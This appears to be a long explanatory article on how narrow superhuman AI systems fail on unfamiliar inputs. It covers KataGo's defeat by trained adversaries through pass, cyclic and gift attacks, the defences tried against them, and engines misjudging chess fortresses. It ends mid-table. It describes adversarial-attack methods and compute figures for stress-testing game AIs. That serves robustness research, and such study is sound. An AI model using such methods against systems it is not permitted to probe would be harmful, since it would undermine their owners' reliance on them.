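# Brittleness of narrow superhuman AI systems outside their training data

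## What it means for a superhuman specialist to be brittle

A narrow AI system does only one task or a small family of related tasks. Some narrow systems now do their task better than any person can. The best programs for chess and for Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, are stronger than any professional. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Forecasts from AI weather models usually score better than those from the physics-based models that meteorological agencies spent decades refining. Researchers have also documented cases in which these same systems fail badly, sometimes on inputs that a beginner or an older program would get right. This is usually called brittleness. Whether a given system counts as brittle depends on what it is compared with, on which inputs, and on how often those inputs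 occur.

### Superhuman against whom

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose a scale for grading AI systems. On their scale, a narrow system has a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and a superhuman one outperforms 100% of humans. They put AlphaFold, the game program AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish at the top level. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, are one level lower, among systems that reach at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Two later papers use the label less strictly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats Deep Blue as an early case of superhuman performance, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts AlphaGo as superhuman in its single domain. The difference matters little, but it shows that the label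 leaves room for judgement.

The measure also varies by field. In Go it is the win rate, and the evidence is partly indirect because top professionals rarely play long matches against programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, argue that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, is superhuman. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, and later versions of KataGo are stronger still. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits, the positions it searches before each move.

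AlphaFold is judged by how closely its predicted structures match those found by experiment, and Morris and colleagues compare it with the world's top scientists. The comparison is slightly odd, because a biologist without AlphaFold would use an older program or a laboratory experiment rather than try to work out the structure unaided. The word "superhuman" hardly fits AI weather models, which are compared with numerical weather prediction, a method that computes forecasts from the equations of atmospheric physics. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that several AI models beat this method on both accuracy and speed.

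Morris and colleagues touch on the same difficulty in discussing driverless cars. Comparing such a car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be of little use to a buyer, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. A workable standard for every system above is therefore to compare it with whatever the user would otherwise rely on.

### Defining brittleness

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes a brittle component as one that works very well within some bounds and breaks readily once its inputs go past them. The definition also needs to require that the alternative copes with the inputs that break the system, because otherwise everything would count as brittle. Wang and colleagues point out that any Go program must have weak spots, since perfect play is computationally infeasible. People have them too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*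 (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) mentions optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. So a narrow system is brittle, in the sense that matters to someone choosing a tool, when its performance drops sharply on unfamiliar inputs that a person or an older method handles.

Lohn doubts that "brittle" describes neural networks in general. He degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and patches that hid part of the image, each at ten strengths. He then tested five standard image classifiers on the results. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though it sometimes fell suddenly. He also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the mid-2010s. On one set of clearly read newspaper text, it got 3.1% of words wrong, compared with 5.0% for human transcribers. On recordings with real background noise, it got 21.6%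 wrong, compared with 11.8% for the humans.

These systems are long out of date, and Lohn did not test people on his own images, so the figures are no guide to current models. The speech results are still instructive because the ranking of the machine and the people reversed even though both got worse and neither collapsed. How sharply performance drops has to be measured, and even a gradual drop can leave a system worse than its alternative.

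### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Its training distribution is the range of inputs in those examples and how often each kind occurs. Modern Go programs such as KataGo learn from self-play, meaning games against copies of themselves. Protein-structure predictors such as AlphaFold learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

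Each source of training data has its own gaps. Self-play can generate as many games as the computing budget allows, but only the kinds that arise when a program plays against itself. The protein archive contains a disproportionate share of molecules that laboratories find convenient to study. A weather record spanning several decades contains few once-in-a-century storms.

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a system receives in use and its training distribution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying such shifts, describes them by sorting inputs into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions of the world. A shift can change familiar domains' shares of the data or introduce a domain that was absent from training. Accuracy can differ a good deal even between domains that were both in the training data. For example, one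 classifier identified land use correctly in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

Not every distribution shift lowers performance much. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of their benchmark because the shifts in them did not reduce performance appreciably. That was sensible for a benchmark of hard cases, but it means the benchmark cannot show how common harmful shifts are.

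A system interpolates when an input falls among its training examples and extrapolates when the input falls beyond them. A model trained on the prices of homes of 50 to 200 square metres interpolates at 120 and extrapolates at 400. The boundary is harder to see with many variables. A house of 190 square metres with a single room is within the training range for both size and number of rooms, but the training data may not include that combination. Checking each variable separately can therefore make an input look closer to the training data than it is. This problem comes up again with weather models that face storms stronger than any in their training data.

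### Average case and worst case

Suppose that the inputs fall into kinds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write q for the share of inputs that belong to a kind and e for the system's error rate on that kind. The expected error over all inputs is the frequency-weighted sum

R = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + q₃e₃ + …

R measures average-case performance. The largest single e measures worst-case performance, which is how badly the system does on the kind of input it handles worst. A kind with a tiny q adds almost nothing to R, however large its e, so a system with an excellent average can still have a terrible worst case.

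Take 10,000 cases, of which 20 are unfamiliar. A specialist system errs on 1% of the ordinary cases and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. A fallback method errs on 2% of cases of either kind. The expected numbers of errors are these:

| | 9,980 ordinary cases | 20 unfamiliar cases | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 99.8 | 12 | 111.8 |
| Fallback | 199.6 | 0.4 | 200 |

Overall, the specialist makes a little over half as many errors as the fallback, but on the 20 unfamiliar cases it makes thirty times as many. If an opponent picks only unfamiliar cases, the specialist's error rate is 60%. It would be higher if the opponent could predict which of those cases the specialist gets wrong.

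Which tool is better depends on numbers that the average leaves out, including the share of unfamiliar cases and the damage an error does. The specialist stays ahead until unfamiliar cases reach about 1.7% of the total, or roughly 170 in 10,000. But even with the original 20 unfamiliar cases, the fallback does less total harm if a mistake on one of them does more than about nine times the damage of an ordinary mistake. This is a realistic worry for weather, where the rarest events often do the most damage.

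*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a more general result. If a system fails on any input at all, then shifting a share η of the probability weight onto such inputs makes the failure rate at least η. The new distribution differs from the old by at most η, measured as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of inputs. The proof mixes the old distribution with a single input on which the system fails. The result is close to obvious, but it shows how little protection a good average gives. In the example, moving 2% of the weight onto cases that the specialist gets wrong would raise its error rate from 1.1% to about 3.1%.

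Ordinary testing does not reliably expose the problem either. Developers usually test a system on examples held back from training, and Lohn notes that these are almost always drawn at random from the same pool as the training data. In the example, a random test of 1,000 cases would contain two unfamiliar ones on average, and about one test in seven would contain none.

A user might still be safe if the system gave some warning. A silent failure is a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. Many systems attach a confidence to each output, and the standard check is calibration, which is how closely those confidences match the share of outputs that are right. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A system can be well calibrated over typical inputs and still fail silently. If the specialist in the example gave 99% confidence on all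 10,000 cases, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because it would be right on 98.9% of them, but it would be right on only 40% of the 20 unfamiliar cases.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes models as often overconfident and considers calibration harder on data unlike the training data. With a good warning, a user could recognise the 20 cases and pass them to the fallback, which would bring the expected errors to about 100 in all, fewer than either method makes alone.

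### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An input can be unfamiliar because an opponent chose it, because it rarely occurs in nature, or because it is a new kind of input. The example does not distinguish between these cases.

An opponent chooses which inputs the system faces and picks those where its error is largest, however rarely they would otherwise occur. The clearest case is the cyclic attack on Go programs, which lures them into forming a ring-shaped group of stones whose danger they misjudge. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), such positions rarely occur in human games, but a player who knows the method can produce them reliably.

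Rare natural inputs make up a small share of what a system encounters, and nobody manipulates that share. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which a driverless car may meet tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or upside down in the hand of a traffic officer. The training data may include a few such cases, and more of them would probably help. The system should also be compared with people, who do poorly on some rare events too; Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

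An input is new in kind if nothing of its kind appeared in training. For example, one test in *WILDS* evaluates a model on molecules built on chemical frameworks that are absent from its training set. Collecting more of the old data does not fill this gap, so the model succeeds only if something it learned from other inputs happens to apply. The line between new and rare inputs is blurred, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because a domain may appear in training at a very low frequency. The line also depends on how the input is described. An upside-down stop sign can be described as an unusual view of a familiar object or as a new object.

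Evidence about one of these failures need not apply to the others, because each depends on something different. A successful attack shows that a bad input exists and that somebody can find it, but not how often it would arise naturally. Lohn observes that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid, yet nobody calls cars brittle for that reason, and that weather does not adapt to exploit weaknesses ("The snow will not change the way it falls"). A long record of good results on natural inputs is weak evidence of safety against an opponent, because those inputs were not chosen to make the system fail. Competence on rare inputs, which may rest on a handful of training examples, is likewise a poor guide to performance on inputs with no training examples.

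Experiments on image classifiers support this. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which models that withstood corrupted images still failed on images from a different dataset, and one in which a method that improved robustness on a standard set of pictures consistently reduced it on satellite images. Hendrycks and colleagues raise only the possibility that systems built to withstand attacks might also cope better with rare events. Until someone tests this for a given system, users of a weather model need its error rates on real storms and an estimate of how often those storms occur, while anyone who uses a program against a determined opponent needs to know the worst failure that opponent can find.

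## Go programs beaten by a strategy that amateurs can learn

In Go, researchers searched directly for the worst failure by training a program solely to beat KataGo. It won almost every game, using a method that a human player then learned from its game records. KataGo's developer and a group including some of the original researchers have since tried several defences, which work well against known attacks but fail against newly trained ones.

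### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Most living groups enclose two separate empty points. The opponent would have to fill both to complete the capture, but a stone placed on either one would have no liberties. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones stay on the board until the end. Two passes in a row end the game. The winner is whoever holds more of the board, counting both stones and surrounded points.

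### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). KataGo can also play from the policy alone, without search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it then plays at about the level of a weak professional.

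Search makes it much stronger. Each visit starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. When it is KataGo's turn in that line, at a position x, the search follows the move c with the highest score

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions examined after move c, and P(c) is the policy's probability for that move. S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of positions examined so far from x onwards and from c onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have hardly been examined. On the opponent's turns, the search uses a mirrored rule that favours moves bad for KataGo. When the search has used all its visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined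 most.

The network learns from self-play. Training adjusts its policy to match the moves the search chose and its value estimate to predict who won. The search relies on the same value estimates, so it corrects a mistaken estimate only if it reaches the moves that expose the mistake.

### Training an adversary against a frozen program

Researchers had attacked game-playing networks before. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents that beat simulated humanoid robots (*Adversarial Policies*, 2020), although those robots played below human level. Timbers and colleagues beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of Go games when the copy used 800 visits (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2022), but it is unclear whether it was superhuman at that setting. Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board (*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*,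 2022), but only when it used fewer than 50 visits and started from positions it would not have reached by itself.

Wang and colleagues set a harder test, in which their program, the adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo, the victim, stayed fixed throughout. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

The researchers adapted KataGo's own training method. In self-play, a program can use its own policy to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of it. The adversary was playing a different program, so its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Another version of the search, which needed more compute, also simulated KataGo's search.

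The adversary started with random settings and would have lost every game against a full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against weak early versions. They moved to a stronger version each time the adversary won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's visits (the amount of search per move) in steps.

In the first result, the pass attack, the adversary secures one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them. The automatic scoring in these games leaves them on the board, so KataGo gets no points for areas that contain them. KataGo passes too early, the adversary passes in turn, and KataGo loses.

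This adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, but KataGo won only three.

Some players objected that KataGo had merely passed, as a polite human would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on the scoring rules they used. The attack is still much less serious than its win rate suggests. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell from 88% at 8 visits to 8% at 16. After a hand-written rule stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

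The researchers then repeated the training against the patched KataGo, eventually giving KataGo up to 131,072 visits per move, and this produced the cyclic attack. The adversary first learned to capture large groups that were short of liberties, but this failed once KataGo searched even moderately. About halfway through training, it switched mainly to capturing ring-shaped groups. It became reliable against strong search only near the end, when it learned to set traps that closed more slowly.

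Training this adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computation. The adversary's network was also much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40.

### A game from opening to collapse

One game that the team's Go expert analysed shows how the cyclic attack works. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary plays White.

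White's opening is poor. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in the same position would also have a large advantage. At move 20, White starts building a small group in one quarter of the board that most players would consider dead. Elsewhere, White plays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to Black.

At move 74, White begins to use the apparently dead stones. Black's stones have been spreading around them, and over the next hundred moves or so Black's stones form a ring. Meanwhile, White builds a wall around the ring. Black's ring now has White's stones on both sides and is running out of liberties.

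Black can still save the ring until White's move 189. The saving moves are simple, and the expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might find them, but KataGo plays elsewhere. After that move, the ring and the game are lost, although play continues for another 109 moves.

In games like this one, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more gradually and are less extreme. A spectator relying on KataGo's estimate would have had almost no warning, although the game had already been lost for some time.

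The expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In every one it had built a ring or something very close to one. In four it missed a chance to capture the ring, and in the other six KataGo broke out. KataGo may have escaped without detecting the danger, because the same moves were also an ordinary way to finish a game it was winning.

### More search helps, but not enough

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more. These results are for KataGo without the passing patch, and the adversary used 600 visits throughout:

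| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at roughly 128 visits, so most of the settings in this table are far above human strength. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. The 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from about 58% to 84%, so the size of the drop between the two rows is uncertain. Ten million visits would be impractical for most users because each move would take more than an hour on a good home computer.

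More search improves KataGo's judgement of these positions. The team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those games came from an earlier version of the adversary. The final version makes the decisive move earlier, on average about 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4, so KataGo has to search further ahead to find the danger. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

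### Other programs and a human player

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it played a different program. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both playing at superhuman settings. Those win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

The method transferred to other programs better when people played it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on KGS, a public Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

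In his method, the player builds a small group and lures the program into surrounding it, then surrounds the resulting ring, and finally makes its capture certain before the program defends. The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, so the attack still takes some skill. Other people have since used it against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, independently confirmed both the pass and cyclic weaknesses.

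### Was it a fair test?

The adversary plays ordinary Go badly. On KGS it played over 2,300 games against the public and ended up with a beginner's rank, and a novice on the research team beat it comfortably. Its wins against KataGo therefore show that it found a specific weakness, because a stronger player would have beaten the novice too. It may have lost some of its other games because its search treated human opponents as if they were KataGo.

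A more serious objection is that the adversary trained on about a million games against an opponent that never changed, with unlimited queries to that opponent's network. Few human champions would seem safe against someone who had practiced that much against a frozen copy of them. These conditions are realistic for KataGo, which anyone can download and run, but much less so for a program whose owner keeps it private, limits access to it or updates it often. Pelrine's wins only partly answer this objection. He had no access to the inner workings of the program he beat on KGS, but he used a method that came from an adversary that had queried KataGo's network freely.

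*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) proposes a standard that avoids part of this argument. In its test, an observer who knows everything about a game may hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill who does not know how the game will turn out. The program is not "human-robust" if the observer can find moments when that person would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program. KataGo fails this test because an amateur can see how to save the ring. A frozen human champion might also lose to a well-prepared opponent, but probably not through a mistake that an amateur could correct.

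The test does not measure how often these weaknesses matter in ordinary use. People had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses before their work.

### What counts as a successful defence

KataGo's developer had already fixed several other weaknesses by hand. Go programs often misread ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn early, so separate code gives KataGo the answer. KataGo also receives a count of each group's liberties. For one family of very complicated openings, the developer added many variations to the training data. Such repairs require someone who knows about the problem and can describe it.

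Tseng and colleagues tested three broader defences against the cyclic attack: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Several of the researchers had also worked on the original attack, so their experiments are more a continuation of that work than an independent check.

The researchers also measured how much compute it took to train each attack. They define robustness to training compute as the least training compute needed to produce an adversary that reaches a given win rate while using no more compute per move than the victim. Nobody can calculate this minimum, because it covers every possible training method, but each successful attack gives an upper limit. The compute used to train the victim is a natural point of comparison, since a copy of the victim would win half the games. An adversary that wins more than half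 with a small fraction of that compute has therefore found a way to win that takes much less training than learning to play as well as the victim.

The table gives their main results. "Compute" is the total compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim. Tseng and colleagues give a higher figure for KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack is listed here as 10% rather than 14%.

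| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
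| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

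### Training on hand-made positions

Beginning in December 2022, Wu set some of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He chose these positions by hand from the adversary's games and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. These games made up 0.08% of self-play games at first, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found new forms of the attack.

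This worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023 that adversary won about 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 when KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a different part of the board. The extra training also cut its win rate against the undefended KataGo from 97% to 56%, so the two versions of KataGo did not have quite the same weakness.

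KataGo continued to train on such positions, and Tseng and colleagues attacked its December 2023 network with two adversaries. They continued training the first from the cyclic attack, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They started the second from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to build rings, in the hope that it would find something new, and it learned the gift attack.

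The gift attack depends on a rule that forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. Without such a rule, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers it two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to take one stone back, but that move is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, which can decide the game.

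The mistake is surprising because KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives a marker for moves the rule forbids. The sacrifice would have gained nothing even if the recapture had been legal. A human could defend simply by not offering the stones. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting already above human strength, but it became much less effective with more search. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness was probably not new.

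In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both the gift and cyclic attacks to its training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the win rate of the December cyclic adversary had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, more elongated rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Because it started from the May 2023 adversary, it needed only 293 more GPU-days of training, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

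That last figure is probably the most important one for a defender. The 9% in the table is the compute needed for the whole attack from the beginning, but someone who already has an old adversary can adapt it to a new KataGo with far less. Training on hand-made positions appears to have made KataGo harder to beat, since none of the new adversaries matched the original's 97% at 4,096 visits, but KataGo did not learn to judge rings in general.

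### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer could add to its training only positions that somebody had found, and he had to preserve the program's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a more aggressive approach. They started with the undefended KataGo of 2022, trained it to resist the current adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated the process nine times. During each defensive phase, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

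The defensive phases went quickly. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against, along with all the earlier ones. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries played ordinary Go very badly. Finding new attacks used about 18 times as much compute as defending against them. In some rounds the adversary made so little progress that the next version of KataGo had only a weak opponent to train against.

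After the ninth defence, the researchers trained the adversary once more. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its rings enclosed small, compact groups, a variation that makes almost no difference to a human defender.

The researchers also tested the final KataGo against an attacker that had not followed the earlier rounds. This new adversary, again started from the early version that did not build rings, learned a cyclic attack anyway. It left many of its own stones open to immediate capture and won when KataGo made an unnecessary connection instead of taking some of them. Its training used about 5% as much compute as KataGo's, and it won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. A second new adversary's win rate fell similarly, from 91% to 5%.

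The repeated rounds therefore protected KataGo against new adversaries when it searched deeply. It is less clear how long that protection would last, because the original adversary had also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly learned to beat deep search. A training curve that has levelled off does not prove that no stronger attack exists. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the 2022 version from which it started won 66% of games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits.

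### Replacing the convolutional network

All the programs that lost to cyclic attacks probably used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer updates each point of the board from nearby points, so information needs several layers to travel around a large group. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that the method fails on larger groups. If he was right, a different type of network might avoid the problem.

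Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. It learned only from self-play games, so it could not have copied the weakness from KataGo. They estimate it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

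The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits without having trained against it. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total as training the victim, because the transformer had received so little training. The extra training alone took about 73% as much compute as the victim's. The experiment shows that convolutions are not necessary for the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. They also mention a program from *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) that combines convolutions with a transformer. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

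### Why rings cause trouble

The shape of the group does seem to matter in itself. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that were nearly identical except that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both, but the value estimates of many KataGo networks differed greatly. The largest differences inside the network appeared in its later layers.

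Wu proposes that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can travel back to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again because it cannot detect the repetition. As a result, it greatly overestimates the group's safety. This would account for KataGo's extreme confidence, but nobody has yet traced such a count inside the network. The transformer result does not rule out this explanation, because a transformer could learn a similar shortcut.

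Another possible cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to create positions that both copies misjudge in the same way. If neither copy knows how to attack a ring, neither loses games by leaving one undefended, and the error can survive millions of games. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training does not guarantee this. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, mainly by elimination, because the vulnerable programs still have it in common after the transformer experiment. They note that the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally.

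A lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation. The nine-round defence devoted 18% of its games to an opponent that kept building rings, yet the resulting program still failed on rings of a slightly different shape. More varied examples might help, since all the adversaries in that defence descended from the same one. A direct test would be to train an equally strong Go program against many different opponents, or with a method designed to approach an unexploitable strategy, and then attack it in the same way. Both kinds of method have worked in other games, but neither paper tested them on Go.

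### KataGo since May 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and it appears to be the newest against which anyone has published an attack of this kind. That same month, KataGo's developers began to release stronger networks with a larger design. The team did not test these because its attack software would have needed extra engineering work. The larger networks may be more robust, but their greater strength is weak evidence of that, since the earlier networks were already far above human level and were still vulnerable.

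Later work has not settled the matter. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original win rate of over 97% against KataGo. It also presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations a game-playing program handles badly and does not need to train an adversary first. A search of this sort that used less compute could matter for Go, because finding new attacks took by far the most compute in the nine-round defence. But it would first have to find weaknesses that persist when KataGo searches deeply.

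Researchers still use KataGo to study ordinary games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's estimates of who will own each point to measure the tension in a position. In games KataGo played against itself, the measure stayed stable as the number of search visits varied from 20 to 200. These are the positions KataGo evaluates best, so the result doesn't show how well it would judge a ring of stones that an opponent had built on purpose.

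## Weaknesses people found in chess, StarCraft and Dota programs

Amateurs could learn the cyclic attack on Go programs, but a trained adversary had to find it first. In chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2, people found weaknesses on their own by composing puzzles or playing the programs. Chess programs still misjudge some positions that people read easily, although they rarely lose to people because of this. People found the weaknesses in the video-game programs between 2017 and 2019, and some of these weaknesses led to losses.

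### Fortresses in chess

A fortress is a defensive position that a player with far fewer pieces can hold forever because the attacker has no way in. Many fortresses are blocked positions, in which opposing pawns stand head to head and the pieces behind them can't get past. A person can often recognise a fortress by checking the few possible entry points.

A chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Until 2020, Stockfish, which dominates engine tournaments, scored positions using rules written by people. Version 12 introduced a neural network that year, as *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes. DeepMind's AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same ideas, have used neural networks from the start.

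Hand-written rules and neural networks can both misjudge a fortress, a chess position in which the side with fewer pieces can hold a draw. Hand-written rules give a lot of weight to extra pieces. A network learns from games in which a side with many extra pieces almost always wins, so it also tends to score that side too high.

Search does not easily correct the mistake. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, or if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The stronger side can delay a repetition by varying its moves, so most of the continuations that an engine examines stop well before the draw, with the extra pieces still on the board.

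### Penrose's position

The physicist Roger Penrose released the best-known example in 2017. White has a king and four pawns, and Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. By the traditional count (pawn 1, bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), Black is 29 points ahead. But Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) explains that Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck among pawns on one side of the board. Only the bishops can move, and all three are confined to dark squares, while White's king and pawns all stand on light ones.

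White has seven legal moves. Four move the king to another light square and draw. Black's bishops can never attack the king there or capture a pawn, and the king can keep moving between light squares indefinitely. The other three are pawn moves. Two of them capture a rook, but all three lose because they free Black's pieces.

The engines of 2017 evaluated the position as an easy win for Black. *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, a Chess.com article, reports that Stockfish 8 put Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?* (Friedel, 2017) reports leads of 31.72 pawns from Fritz 13 and 24.91 from Houdini 5. These scores are not far from the 29-pawn lead given by a simple count of material. The Penrose Institute, which publicised the puzzle, said that Fritz had looked 20 moves ahead, well short of the 50 moves that would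 produce a draw.

The institute hoped the puzzle would show how human thought differs from computation. Friedel was not convinced by the reasoning. Later experiments support him, because AlphaZero learned to judge such positions once its training included them.

A wrong score also does not always lead to a wrong move, since an engine playing White might still choose one of the king moves. The error matters more to someone who uses the engine to analyse the position, or earlier in a game, when the engine decides whether to let its opponent build a fortress.

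### A team of different chess players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested whether a varied group of players would do better than a single player. They trained a version of AlphaZero with ten players in one network. Nine received an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and the tenth aimed only to win.

The researchers tested the team on 53 positions, including Penrose's puzzle, variations on it and other fortresses. They scored a loss as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1, and counted a position as solved if the program's estimate after search was within 0.25 of the right value. The AlphaZero programs searched 100 million continuations per position. The other engines had 20 minutes, which Zahavy and colleagues treat as equivalent.

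| Program | Positions solved |
|---|---|
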